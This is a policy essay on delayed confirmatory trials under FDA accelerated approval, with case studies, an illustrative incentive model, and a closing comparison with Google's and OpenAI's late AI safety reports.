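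Average times have fallen. In one analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, the average cancer drug took 4.3 years to go from accelerated to full approval in 1992 to 2013, and 2.3 years in 2014 to 2024. For uses that were withdrawn, the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. However, most of the later period came before FDORA, and the figures don't separate trials by when they started. If the periods refer to dates of accelerated approval, the later averages also leave out slow cases from recent years, because a drug given accelerated approval in 2022 could be counted only if its case was settled within about two years.

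Anbil says that FDA's policy responds to data linking an early start to timely completion, but gives no figures. The European research on studies in children also suggests this link, but it covered different studies under a different law.

Comparing confirmatory trials by when they started wouldn't settle the matter either. A company that starts early may have more money, more confidence in its drug, or a disease for which patients are easier to find, and any of these could also make the trial finish sooner. An earlier start also shortens the wait for results after approval even if patients join no faster. If a five-year trial starts two years before approval, its results arrive three years after approval instead of five. Regulators can also shorten that wait by approving the drug later, which harms patients if the drug works.

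It is still reasonable to expect the rule to help, because patients who enrolled before approval don't have to be recruited afterwards, and a company whose trial is already running can't put off starting it. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and it may be small for a trial that has enrolled only five patients by the time of approval.

### Pepaxto and the new withdrawal procedure

FDA approved Pepaxto on February 26, 2021, for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had already received at least four treatments. It based the approval on how 97 patients responded in a trial with no comparison group. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 495 patients to Pepaxto or another drug. The sponsor, Oncopeptides, sent FDA the first results on May 7, 2021.

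Pepaxto hadn't delayed the cancer's progression as the trial required, and the median survival of patients who took it was about five months shorter. Their risk of death was about 10% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 44% higher, so the difference could have been due to chance. As with Makena, though, FDA didn't have to prove harm. Oncopeptides reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group, contrary to the agreed analysis plan, and concluded that Pepaxto had delayed progression. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) rejects that reanalysis.

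In October 2021 the company asked FDA to withdraw Pepaxto's approval, then changed its mind in January 2022. An advisory committee voted 14 to 2 that September that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. On July 7, 2023, FDA proposed to withdraw the approval, making Pepaxto the first drug to go through the new procedure. Peter Marks, who headed FDA's center for biological products and had not been involved in the proposal, heard the appeal. He met both sides for two hours on October 2 and ordered the withdrawal on February 23, 2024.

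Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) calculate in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* that that withdrawal took 231 days from the proposal. Makena's had taken 30 months. Marks said the new law helped because everyone involved "knew what needed to happen at the right times" (Pink Sheet, *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*).

Pepaxto was also an easier case. Oncopeptides wasn't marketing the drug during the proceedings, so it had less to gain by drawing them out, and there were only four public comments. Pepaxto's survival results were worrying, whereas FDA's reviewers had few safety concerns about Makena. Gaffney adds that FDA was busy with Covid-19 during much of the Makena case. The law's clearest contribution was to spare FDA a second committee meeting. But FDA had withdrawn Avastin's breast cancer approval in 2011 under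 the old rules, in 11 months and over its maker's objections.

The new procedure also shortens only the last part of the process. FDA had Pepaxto's results for 26 months before it proposed withdrawing the drug, longer than the 19 months between Makena's results and its proposed withdrawal. The company's change of mind explains some of that delay, but FDA then took almost ten months to act on the committee's vote.

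Marks's decision may matter more for future cases than how quickly he made it. Like Makena's owner, Oncopeptides wanted to keep its drug on sale, perhaps for a narrower group of patients, during another study. Marks ruled that this would go against Congress's intent. He treated the possible narrower use as a separate question from whether the existing approval should stand.

### Withdrawals that companies agreed to

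By April 2026, companies had appealed only three of FDA's proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval, for Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto. The other companies gave up their approvals without that fight. Withdrawals since the start of 2024 include:

| Drug | Use | Approved | Withdrawn | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepaxto | Multiple myeloma | February 2021 | February 2024 | FDA decision after an appeal |
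| Aliqopa | Follicular lymphoma | September 2017 | March 2024 | Voluntary, after a failed trial |
| Truseltiq | Bile duct cancer | May 2021 | May 2024 | No appeal |
| Exkivity | Lung cancer | September 2021 | July 2024 | No appeal |
| Oxbryta | Sickle cell disease | 2019 | 2024 | Voluntary, after evidence of harm |
| Trodelvy | Urothelial cancer only | April 2021 | November 2024 | Voluntary, after a failed trial |
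| Ocaliva | A chronic liver disease | 2016 | 2025 | Voluntary, at FDA's request |
| Tazverik | A sarcoma and a lymphoma | 2020 | 2026 | Voluntary, after evidence of harm |

A company can be under considerable pressure when it "voluntarily" withdraws a drug. FDA refused full approval for Ocaliva, found further safety problems and halted the drug's clinical development before its maker complied with the agency's request to withdraw it.

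FDA's *Withdrawn*, which lists cancer drugs, shows 14 uses withdrawn in 2021 and 2022, before FDORA could have had any effect. As of May 2026, it showed nine more since then, none dated 2025. These dates don't support the theory that FDORA led to the withdrawals because companies give in more easily when FDA can force them out. FDA's cancer office had started an industry-wide review of accelerated approvals before Congress acted. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) reported that the review led to four voluntary withdrawals within about ten weeks. Withdrawals may have fallen later because FDA had cleared most of the old cases.

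The withdrawal of Tazverik shows how a trial can protect patients without FDA using its new powers. Ipsen (2026) announced on March 9 that it would withdraw the drug from all its markets, after about six years on sale. In a trial combining Tazverik with two other drugs, 18 of the 318 patients taking it (5.7%) had developed new blood cancers, compared with none in the control group. Three of the 18 died. FDA had known of the risk when it approved the drug in 2020, but the rate then appeared to be 1.7%. The trial's independent monitors recommended that participants stop taking Tazverik immediately, and Ipsen decided to withdraw it shortly afterwards.

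### Failed and late trials that did not end in withdrawal

FDA has also used its discretion to broaden approval of a drug whose confirmatory trial missed its main goal. The drug, Elevidys, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In the trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. In June 2024, four months after Marks removed Pepaxto, FDA gave Elevidys full approval for boys who could walk and extended its use to those who couldn't.

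FDA pointed to better results on secondary measures, such as the time taken to stand up, and families said these mattered to them. Three review teams and two senior officials had recommended against the decision, according to Anbil. After two boys who couldn't walk died of acute liver failure, FDA asked the maker, Sarepta, to stop shipping Elevidys. In November 2025 FDA limited the drug to patients who can walk and added its strongest type of warning.

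Sarepta also sells Exondys 51, which FDA approved for the same disease in 2016. The company did not produce the required confirmatory data on time, but the drug is still on sale. In November 2025 Sarepta published confirmatory results for two related drugs, and neither had significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. The company still plans to seek full approval for both.

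The FDA has withdrawn three drugs despite a company's appeal, and in each case the confirmatory trial had failed. The FDA has not yet forced a drug off the market because its trial was late. A company with a stalled trial may therefore be less likely to be forced to withdraw its drug than one whose completed trial failed.

### What the official reviews can tell us

FDORA created a council within FDA to keep accelerated approval consistent. The council met three times in 2025 and heard an update on the 180-day reports, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. The council's report counts 14 new accelerated approvals by December 4 but omits the figure that would be most useful, the number of confirmatory trials that were late.

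Earlier figures are a poor basis for comparison. The inspector general found 35 of 104 applications late, or 34%, which is twice FDA's 17% for September 2024, but the two figures were counted differently. The inspector general counted an application with several trials as late if any one of them was late, while FDA counted each requirement separately. The wave of withdrawals could also have lowered FDA's figure without any trial running faster, by removing unfinished trials from the count.

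In January 2025 the inspector general published a review of 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three: the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena. The investigators chose 10 of the 24 after people they interviewed had raised concerns about them, so the review can't be used to estimate how many accelerated approvals are questionable. All three approvals came before FDORA. The concerns were about how FDA had decided to approve the drugs, which FDORA's provisions for earlier confirmatory trials and faster withdrawals don't address.

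The inspector general recommended that FDA define when the new council must advise on an application. FDA rejected that recommendation but agreed to keep better records of its meetings with sponsors (Caffrey, 2025, *OIG Report Seeks Better Oversight, Records for FDA’s Accelerated Approvals*).

ICER's April 2026 assessment was more favorable. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that the reforms had been well received and saw reason to believe the pathway could perform better without slowing patients' access to promising drugs. They drew on interviews with 15 people and a meeting of insurers, drug companies and patient advocates, so the assessment is better evidence of what those involved think than of how trials have changed. Insurers still suspected some companies of delaying bad results, and companies replied that the vast majority of them act in good faith.

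### The objection from rare diseases

A company that must start its confirmatory trial before approval has to pay for the trial before it can sell the drug. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) warns that this could be costly and slow. Tobolowsky and colleagues add that FDA wants to agree on the trial's design soon after phase II, when the agency and the company may still be arguing over whether the drug can use the accelerated pathway. A large company can afford that risk, but a small one with a single drug for a rare disease may have no money for the trial until FDA approves the drug.

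Stealth BioTherapeutics was in roughly that position with Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, an inherited disease that damages the heart muscle and affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. The company planned to pay for confirmatory trials by selling a priority review voucher, which entitles its owner to a faster FDA review of another drug. Stealth would get the voucher only if Forzinity was approved, so it could not have used the proceeds to start a trial if FDA had required one to be running before approval.

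FDA approved Forzinity in September 2025 and let Stealth begin enrollment in early 2026. Stealth had first applied in 2021, and the wait was mainly because FDA thought the evidence inadequate, not because of the "underway" rule. The drug had failed in the randomized part of its trial, and FDA turned down two applications before suggesting muscle strength as a surrogate measure. The case shows why small companies fear the rule, but FDA did make an exception. The draft guidance doesn't say how rare a disease must be to qualify for an exception, so the next company can't plan on getting one.

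Lynch, who has argued with other researchers for stronger requirements after approval, told RAPS that flexible approvals are reasonable "so long as FDA is also able to enforce these postmarket study requirements". RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reported that FDA also said in its December 2024 draft guidance that it wouldn't consider accelerated approval if a sound confirmatory trial wasn't feasible. On that view, a rare disease can justify starting the trial later, but it can't justify approving a drug when no sound trial is feasible.

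Starting a trial later is also riskier when patients are few. Makena's sponsor could look for women in Russia and Ukraine after Americans stopped enrolling. But when there are fewer than 150 patients in the country, each one who takes the approved drug outside the trial is much harder to replace.

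## Why the incentive to finish weakens once a product is on sale

A company that needs a trial to win approval earns nothing from its drug until the trial is done. Once the drug is on sale, the company earns money whether or not it finishes the next study, and a bad result could end that income. A small model with invented numbers shows how much this changes the company's incentives, and why the fines FDA can impose barely affect them.

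### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a company can finish a study either this year or next year. Which pays better depends on these quantities:

- V is the yearly profit from selling the drug: $100 million.
- p is the chance that the study's result will keep the drug off the market or end its sales: 0.3, or 30%.
- C is the cost of the study: $30 million.
- r is the interest rate, meaning the return the company earns on money it hasn't spent yet: 0.1, or 10% a year.
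- q is the chance that FDA will fine the company for a year's delay: 0.01, or 1%.
- F is the size of that fine: $10 million.
- u is the profit the company can expect to lose because a good result arrives a year later. It differs so much between drugs that the example leaves it open.

Before approval, the company can sell the drug only if the study succeeds, which has a 70% chance. Delaying the study by a year therefore costs it (1 − p)V, or $70 million, on average, and it can't make up the lost year if its patents expire on the same date either way. The delay also lets it spend C a year later and earn rC, or $3 million, in interest. Overall, delay leaves it $67 million worse off.

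After approval, the company keeps selling during the extra year whatever the study would have found. In the 30% of cases where the result would have ended sales, delay gives it another year's profit, which is worth pV, or $30 million on average. With the $3 million in interest, it gains $33 million. Against that, it faces an average fine of qF, or $0.1 million, and loses u:

Gain from a year's delay = pV + rC − qF − u = $32.9 million − u

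Not finishing the study would lose the company $67 million before approval but gain it up to $32.9 million afterward, even though the drug and the study are the same. Most of that gain comes from selling a drug that the study would have taken off the market.

### Which numbers matter

Changing one part of the example at a time shows what drives the result:

| Change to the example | Yearly gain from delay, before subtracting u |
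|---|---|
| No change | $32.9 million |
| FDA is ten times as likely to fine the company (q = 0.1) | $32.0 million |
| The company is certain to pay $15.1 million, the most it can owe in one proceeding | $17.9 million |
| The study costs twice as much (C = $60 million) | $35.9 million |
| The drug earns a tenth as much (V = $10 million) | $5.9 million |
| The company is confident of a good result (p = 0.05) | $7.9 million |
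| The result can't end sales (p = 0) | $2.9 million |

The fine has little effect on the company's incentive to finish the study. If the chance of being fined were 1%, the fine would have to be about $3.3 billion to make delay unprofitable. The drug's profit and the chance of losing it matter far more.

The incentive to finish also depends on u, the increase in yearly profit from a good result. Because the company has only a 70% chance of that result, u would have to be about $47 million to outweigh the gain from delay. An increase that large is possible if insurers or doctors are waiting for proof before covering or prescribing the drug, but less likely if the drug already sells well on its preliminary evidence.

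The chance p also depends on whether somebody acts on a bad result, not just on whether the drug works, and FDA finds acting hard. Matthew Herder, a health law scholar at Dalhousie University in Canada, interviewed 23 current and former FDA leaders for *Pharmaceutical Drugs of Uncertain Value* (2019). One told him that this was in some ways a bigger problem than getting the study done, because by then patients believe in the drug and many people have money in it. Another, recalling the fight over Avastin's breast cancer approval, said that "the companies view it as a vested right".

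A company that expects FDA to leave a failed drug on sale has less to fear from finishing the study, but the study then does less for patients. Faster withdrawals after failed trials protect patients once the result is in, but they also give a company with a doubtful drug more reason to delay the result. FDA could offset this by forcing drugs off the market when their trials are late, but it has not yet done so.

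### Why most companies finish anyway

The company faces the same choice again next year, so if nothing changed, under the model it would never finish. Most companies do finish eventually. Citeline's *Post-Marketing Progress* reports that John Jenkins of FDA called the belief that companies don't complete most of their commitments an "urban legend", and they did finish most of the studies in the old backlog. For many drugs, then, u must be large, or the company must have some other reason to finish.

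*New Research Questions FDA's Reliance on and Inability to Enforce Postmarketing Requirements* (Brennan, 2019) reports Herder's explanation that companies probably keep to the terms of a requirement because the approved use is one of several they plan to submit, not because they fear enforcement. A company with two more applications coming wants the reviewers to trust it. In the model, losing that trust is a further penalty for delay, and it could easily outweigh any fine. The evidence is indirect because Herder interviewed regulators rather than the companies whose motives he describes.

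Voluntary trials of approved drugs suggest that new markets attract research money. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* looked at drugs that FDA had approved without asking for further clinical studies. It found 600 later trials of 31 such drugs, and only 12% of the trials were solely about the first approved use, as RAPS (2019) reported. Most tested new uses or wider groups of patients. Universities also run trials of approved drugs, so these figures don't reflect only companies' choices.

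FDA doesn't always use the leverage it has when a company applies for approval of another drug. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) describes how Sarepta won accelerated approval for Exondys 51 in 2016, with a confirmatory trial due by May 2021. While the drug's benefit was still unconfirmed, FDA approved two more Sarepta drugs for the same disease on the same surrogate measure, one in late 2019 and the other in early 2021. Sarepta hadn't yet missed its deadline, but it had learned that it could expand its business without finishing the first trial.

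Companies say they take the studies seriously. FDA commissioned the *Postmarketing Commitments Study Final Report* (2008), which examined 743 voluntary commitments attached to approvals from fiscal 2002 to 2005. Nearly all of the 18 companies interviewed called the work a high priority, and most checked their own entries in FDA's public database. Fourteen said that stronger enforcement wouldn't change how they handled their commitments. Companies have an obvious reason to say this to a contractor working for their regulator. But the model also predicts that stronger enforcement would change little if the threatened penalty is small compared with the drug's profits.

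### Which studies run late

In FDA's count for September 2024, children's studies were late far more often than confirmatory trials after accelerated approval. If fear of losing sales were the main cause of delay, the confirmatory trials should be late most often, because a bad result threatens the whole approval, while a children's study usually can't end sales to adults. Weaker penalties for late children's studies may explain part of the gap. But for many of these studies p is close to zero, so the company gains little from delay in the model. The difficulty of the trials, or the lack of any reward for finishing them, probably matters more there.

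Cancer trials fit Herder's explanation better. In the study by Deshmukh and colleagues, confirmatory trials for cancer uses were late about half as often as the others. A cancer drug often has several possible uses. Avastin did, and Herder says its maker ran the breast cancer trial fairly efficiently, even though the result led to withdrawal. However, FDA's cancer office has pushed companies harder than other parts of the agency have, and the study's non-cancer group was small.

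RAPS reports that the same study found 62% of trials of small-molecule drugs (ordinary chemical medicines, as opposed to biologics) were late. Trial length doesn't seem to explain much of this, because the medians HCPLive gives are similar, at 3.8 years for small molecules and 3.3 for biologics.

The *Postmarketing Commitments Study Final Report* lists the sale of a product to another company among the reasons studies are delayed. A company planning to sell a drug has a motive to avoid a bad result before the deal closes, because a failed trial would lower the price. But the delay may also occur because the new owner's staff need time to take over a complicated trial, even if everyone wants a quick result.

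The incentive to finish should also weaken as patent expiry approaches, although this is a prediction of the model and not an established finding. Suppose generic copies will arrive in four years and the study also takes four years. A good result would come too late to add much profit, and a bad one would come when few sales were left to lose, so the company would get almost nothing for the $30 million it spent on the study. Makena's sponsor finished its trial even though the drug's protection from competitors ran out before the result was known.

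### Aduhelm and Medicare

A decision by Medicare, which covers most Americans over 65, changed the finances of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval on June 7, 2021, because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It was much less clear whether the drug also slowed the disease, since one of its two phase III trials had met its main goal and the other had not, according to NeurologyLive (2024). Biogen, its maker, initially charged $56,000 per patient per year.

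FDA set 2030 as the completion date for the confirmatory trial, ENVISION. Under the usual rules, Biogen could have sold a drug whose benefit was unconfirmed for nine years without being late. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, Jerry Avorn, a Harvard physician who studies drug regulation, called the nine years "unconscionable" and pointed out that for many years FDA's figures wouldn't count the trial as delayed.

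FDA approval doesn't always oblige Medicare to pay for a drug, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had to make its own decision about Aduhelm. On January 11, 2022, CMS (2022) proposed to cover Aduhelm and similar drugs only for patients in qualifying clinical trials. Biogen sent FDA the final protocol for ENVISION that March. CMS's final coverage policy, in *Medicare Coverage Policy for Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid* (2022), followed on April 7. Medicare would pay for a drug that FDA had approved on a surrogate measure only for patients in a randomized trial. If a drug had shown a direct benefit to patients, Medicare would also pay for it in less demanding studies, including ones that collected data through a registry of patients in ordinary care.

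CMS's policy cut V, the profit from selling an unconfirmed drug, and raised u, the reward for confirming that it worked. CMS wasn't punishing Biogen for being late, and Medicare doesn't consider a drug's cost in such decisions, according to CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet*. Suppose the policy reduced yearly profit from $100 million to $10 million, and a good result would restore the full amount. Delay would now gain the company about $6 million and cost it 70% of $90 million, or $63 million. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show how a payer can make prompt completion worthwhile without imposing a fine.

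Medicare's policy also made Aduhelm harder to get outside a trial, so patients had more reason to join one than American women had with Makena. ENVISION had more than 200 sites and about 1,000 patients by the time Biogen abandoned it, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. It's unknown how many of those patients joined because of the policy.

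Biogen could also abandon the drug, a third option that the model leaves out. It began reviewing its research spending in January 2023 and looked for a partner or outside funding for Aduhelm, but found neither. On January 31, 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the ENVISION trial. It said it had considered the time and investment the trial required, and the advances likely in the field before Aduhelm could win full approval. It denied that safety or efficacy concerns were behind the decision. Closing the program cost about $60 million.

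Biogen's announcement doesn't mention Medicare, so the policy's part in the decision is an inference. The inference is reasonable because most potential patients were old enough for Medicare, but there were other causes. Before Aduhelm was approved, FDA's outside advisers had questioned whether it worked. Biogen also had a share in a competing drug, Leqembi, which won full approval in 2023. Citeline's *Biogen Closes The Book On The Aduhelm Saga* mentions both Leqembi and the failed launch in explaining how Aduhelm faded. Biogen planned to move much of the money it saved into its other Alzheimer's work.

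Medicare's restriction probably kept many patients from taking an unproven drug, but ENVISION still ended without answering whether Aduhelm slows the disease. Patients in the trial could receive infusions until May 1, 2024, and others with prescriptions could continue until November 1, according to BrightFocus' *Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued* (2024). Cutting a company's income from an unconfirmed product gives it more reason to finish the study than to delay it, but the company may prefer to abandon the study altogether.

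### Other reasons for delay

A study can run late even if the company wants the result. Trouble enrolling patients was the most common reason for delay in the *Postmarketing Commitments Study Final Report*, accounting for 29% of the 91 delayed commitments. Protocols that were late or that FDA hadn't accepted came next. Very few toxicology studies outside the clinic ran late, partly because they don't need to recruit patients, according to FDA staff. They are also simpler.

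Standards of care also change. If a better treatment appears halfway through a trial, patients may leave, and doctors may no longer consider the comparison treatment ethical. The company then has to redesign the trial or persuade FDA that it is no longer needed. Advances in the field can also weaken the commercial case for finishing, as Biogen's worry about them shows.

FDA causes some of the delay. In the commissioned study's small sample, FDA reviewers missed their 12-month goal for final reports 39% of the time. Several companies said that slow comments on their protocols had forced them either to start without FDA's feedback or to fall behind. FDA also has an incentive to put new drugs first, because drug companies have paid it fees since 1992 in return for target times on reviewing them. One official told Herder that an application for a promising new therapy is "the squeaky wheel that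 gets the grease" and would probably get higher priority than a protocol for a study after approval.

The rush before approval also produces poor plans. FDA reviewers usually spotted the need for a study early, but in 65% of cases they told the company in the last stage of the review. Companies said they usually agreed to get approval on time, and sometimes found later that the study was hard to run. Of the commitments companies heard about in that stage, 29% were delayed, compared with 16% of those they heard about earlier. Harder studies may also take longer to identify, which could account for some of the gap. Mezher (2018), in *Researchers Suggest Changes to Shorten Postmarketing Requirement Timelines*, reported that researchers at Yale and Dartmouth also suggested identifying required studies earlier in the review.

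Herder would go further and suspend the FDA's six-month target for reviewing a drug until the company had a clear protocol for its confirmatory trial. The company would then settle the protocol while delay was still costing it sales.

It can be hard to tell afterward why a required trial started late. FDA approved Mylotarg, a leukemia drug, in May 2000 and left the design of the required trial to the company. The trial began in 2004 and ended early because the drug showed no benefit and some participants had died from its toxic effects. The company withdrew Mylotarg in 2010. Weak incentives could explain the four years before the trial started, but so could a vague requirement or arguments over the design, and Herder says the reason isn't clear.

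### Telling the explanations apart

Slow recruitment and weak incentives are hard to separate as causes of delay because a company decides how hard to recruit. It can open the study at more hospitals, pay for patients' travel or hire more staff. A company losing $70 million a year to delay would probably do all three, while one that gains from delay might do none and truthfully report that enrollment was slow. Researchers would therefore need data on the company's effort, such as how many sites it opened and when, as well as on how many patients joined.

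They could also divide each delay by who was responsible for the next step. A company mostly controls how long it takes to write a protocol, but not how long FDA takes to comment on it. In the commissioned study, companies submitted almost a quarter of their protocols late, at a stage before patient recruitment begins. This suggests that recruitment did not cause those delays, though FDA's late notice may explain some of them.

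Another test is to compare a company's required studies with trials it runs to get the same drug approved for new uses. If both kinds need similar patients and the required ones take much longer, recruitment alone can't explain the difference. Trial results would also help, because companies often know more than outsiders about how well a drug is likely to do. If they delay to protect sales, late trials should fail more often than on-time trials of similar difficulty.

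Researchers could test Herder's account by comparing companies that have another application coming up at FDA with companies that don't. If he is right, the first group should finish comparable studies sooner, and a company should slow down after its last planned application is approved. Sudden changes like Medicare's decision on Aduhelm are also useful, because they change the value of a result overnight while the number of eligible patients and the difficulty of the trial stay roughly the same.

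## Safety reports and tests promised for after release: Gemini 2.5 Pro and other AI cases

On March 25, 2025, Google released the large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It said the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". Google published the report in pieces over the next three months, which is quick by the standards of drug studies, but it had set no date for doing so. Outsiders still can't tell whether the company finished its dangerous capability evaluations before or after the public release.

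### From release to full report

Google called the release "experimental", but by early April it had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out that the word "safety" didn't appear in Google's announcement.

On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card describing them when it launched the production version.

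Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after release, when it relabelled the model a "preview". The card was about seven pages long, much of it on the model's design and its scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It compared how often the new model and an older one broke Google's content rules, but gave no results on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

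On April 28, 34 days after release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included those results, which gave outsiders some reason for concern. For each kind of danger, Google defines a critical capability level at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning. According to the May 9 edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model was below every critical level but had passed the alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. In the main cyber benchmark, it solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones, which Google sets at the level of an experienced professional.

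Google thought that revisions over the next few months could bring the model to the critical level for cyberattacks. It promised to test more often and to speed up its work on safeguards. For almost five weeks, people had been using a model that exceeded one of Google's warning thresholds, and Google had not published that fact.

A longer technical report followed in June, after Google had released the full version. Google had promised to publish it at that stage.

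Google took longest to disclose who outside the company had tested the model. In April it didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined the model. The longer card mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. In August Google told TIME that it had shared the model with testers including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received it only after the March release.

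TIME published that answer on August 29, alongside an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI and signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its international commitments. They asked it to publish safety reports on a fixed timeline, name the outside testers for each release, and give the dates of their tests.

### What Google had promised

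Google made the relevant promises, all voluntary, at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A model is in scope if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports should cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

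The promise about reports has no deadline. The document's introduction describes a duty to "make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public", and treats testing and publishing results as parts of that duty. But the numbered commitment doesn't repeat the word "before", so a company could publish a year after release and claim to have kept it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the document's stated reason for the reports, that people should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first month couldn't do that.

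The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has 16 original signatories and is more specific about testing. Companies agree in the first paragraph to assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider internal evaluations and external ones, such as those by home governments, "as appropriate". They promise in the seventh paragraph to be publicly transparent about all this, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information. They agree in the eighth to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

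The Seoul text sets deployment as the deadline for testing but sets no deadline for reporting. The only calendar deadline applies to safety frameworks, which companies had to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google had published its framework in May 2024, well before that deadline, and updated it in the month of the summit.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of the first paragraph of the commitments and explicitly violated the eighth. The second charge is stronger, because reporters asked Google directly about government testing and it didn't answer. Google could reply that it did answer in August and that the paragraph sets no deadline. On that view, Google kept its promise, but five months late, when the answer was of little use to anyone who had to decide in April whether to trust the model.

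The charge about the first paragraph is weaker. Publishing a report late doesn't prove that the assessment was done late, and the words "as appropriate" let companies decide which outside tests they need. PauseAI also cuts the words "internal and" from its quotation, which makes outside testing sound more central than it is in the original. Google's home government is that of the United States, so the text didn't clearly require Google to give the British institute the model before release, although Google had shared earlier generations of Gemini with the institute.

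Drug sponsors have less room for this kind of argument because their studies normally have due dates. An outsider can tell that a sponsor missed one without having to interpret the promise.

### Google's defense

Google denied breaking any promise. In April it called the suggestion "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*), and in August it said it was fulfilling its public commitments. It argued that it had tested the model before release and that an experimental release or preview isn't the final product.

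The distinction between a preview and a final release has a sensible basis. Doshi said that Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. A full report on a model that is about to change may soon be out of date. But Google had already offered this model to all its free users, and the chance of misuse depends on what a model can do and who can reach it, whatever its label.

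Neither set of commitments makes an exception for previews. The White House text covers "public releases". The Seoul text uses "deploying" without defining it, so the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Google itself chose when to drop the "preview" label, and so when its full report was due. A drug company has no such choice, because FDA decides when a drug is approved.

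Google also told Fortune that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that this could leave out versions that Google adapts for uses such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the original model.

### A late report, and possibly a late test

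The safety report was late if users should have had it when they got the model. The British institute's testing also came after release. It is harder to tell whether Google's own evaluations of dangerous capabilities were late.

When the short card came out with results missing, Bankston suggested that Google might still not have finished its safety testing, or that it might have finished but adopted a policy of holding back the results until the model was available to all its users.

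Google's statements are consistent with either. On April 2 it said that its testing before release included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's model cards list dangerous capability evaluations separately from both, so the statement didn't clearly cover them. Google went further in the April 16 card, writing that it had held a range of evaluations "prior to release". Its list of them included those under its safety framework, which are the dangerous capability evaluations.

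In the May 9 edition, however, Google dropped "prior to release" from that sentence and put the dangerous capability evaluations in their own section, where it doesn't say when it ran them. Google also wrote there that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It would have needed that reassurance less if it had already had complete results for Gemini 2.5 at release.

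None of this proves that Google tested late. The company may have cut the words for style, and the remark about Gemini 2.0 may only describe its normal testing schedule. A 17-page report can also take weeks to write after the last test. It seems plausible that Google had run some of the evaluations by March 25 and completed others afterwards, but this can't be confirmed from the documents because Google didn't give the date each evaluation ended.

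The 34-day delay was shorter than an earlier one at Google. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported that the company's previous results on dangerous capabilities came out in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

Publicity may have helped get the short card published. Fortune published its first article about the missing report on April 9, and the card appeared a week later. This timing is weak evidence, because Google may have planned to publish the card with the preview anyway. But publicity would plausibly work better on a developer with finished tests to publish than on a drug company that still has to run a study in children.

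### OpenAI: a late report and a refusal

OpenAI released a research tool called Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" and gave the publication Transformer some information about the tests when asked. OpenAI seems to have already run the tests and only reported them late, but outsiders had to take its word for that until the report came out.

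Two months later OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for another model, GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This argument fits the wording of the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the current frontier.

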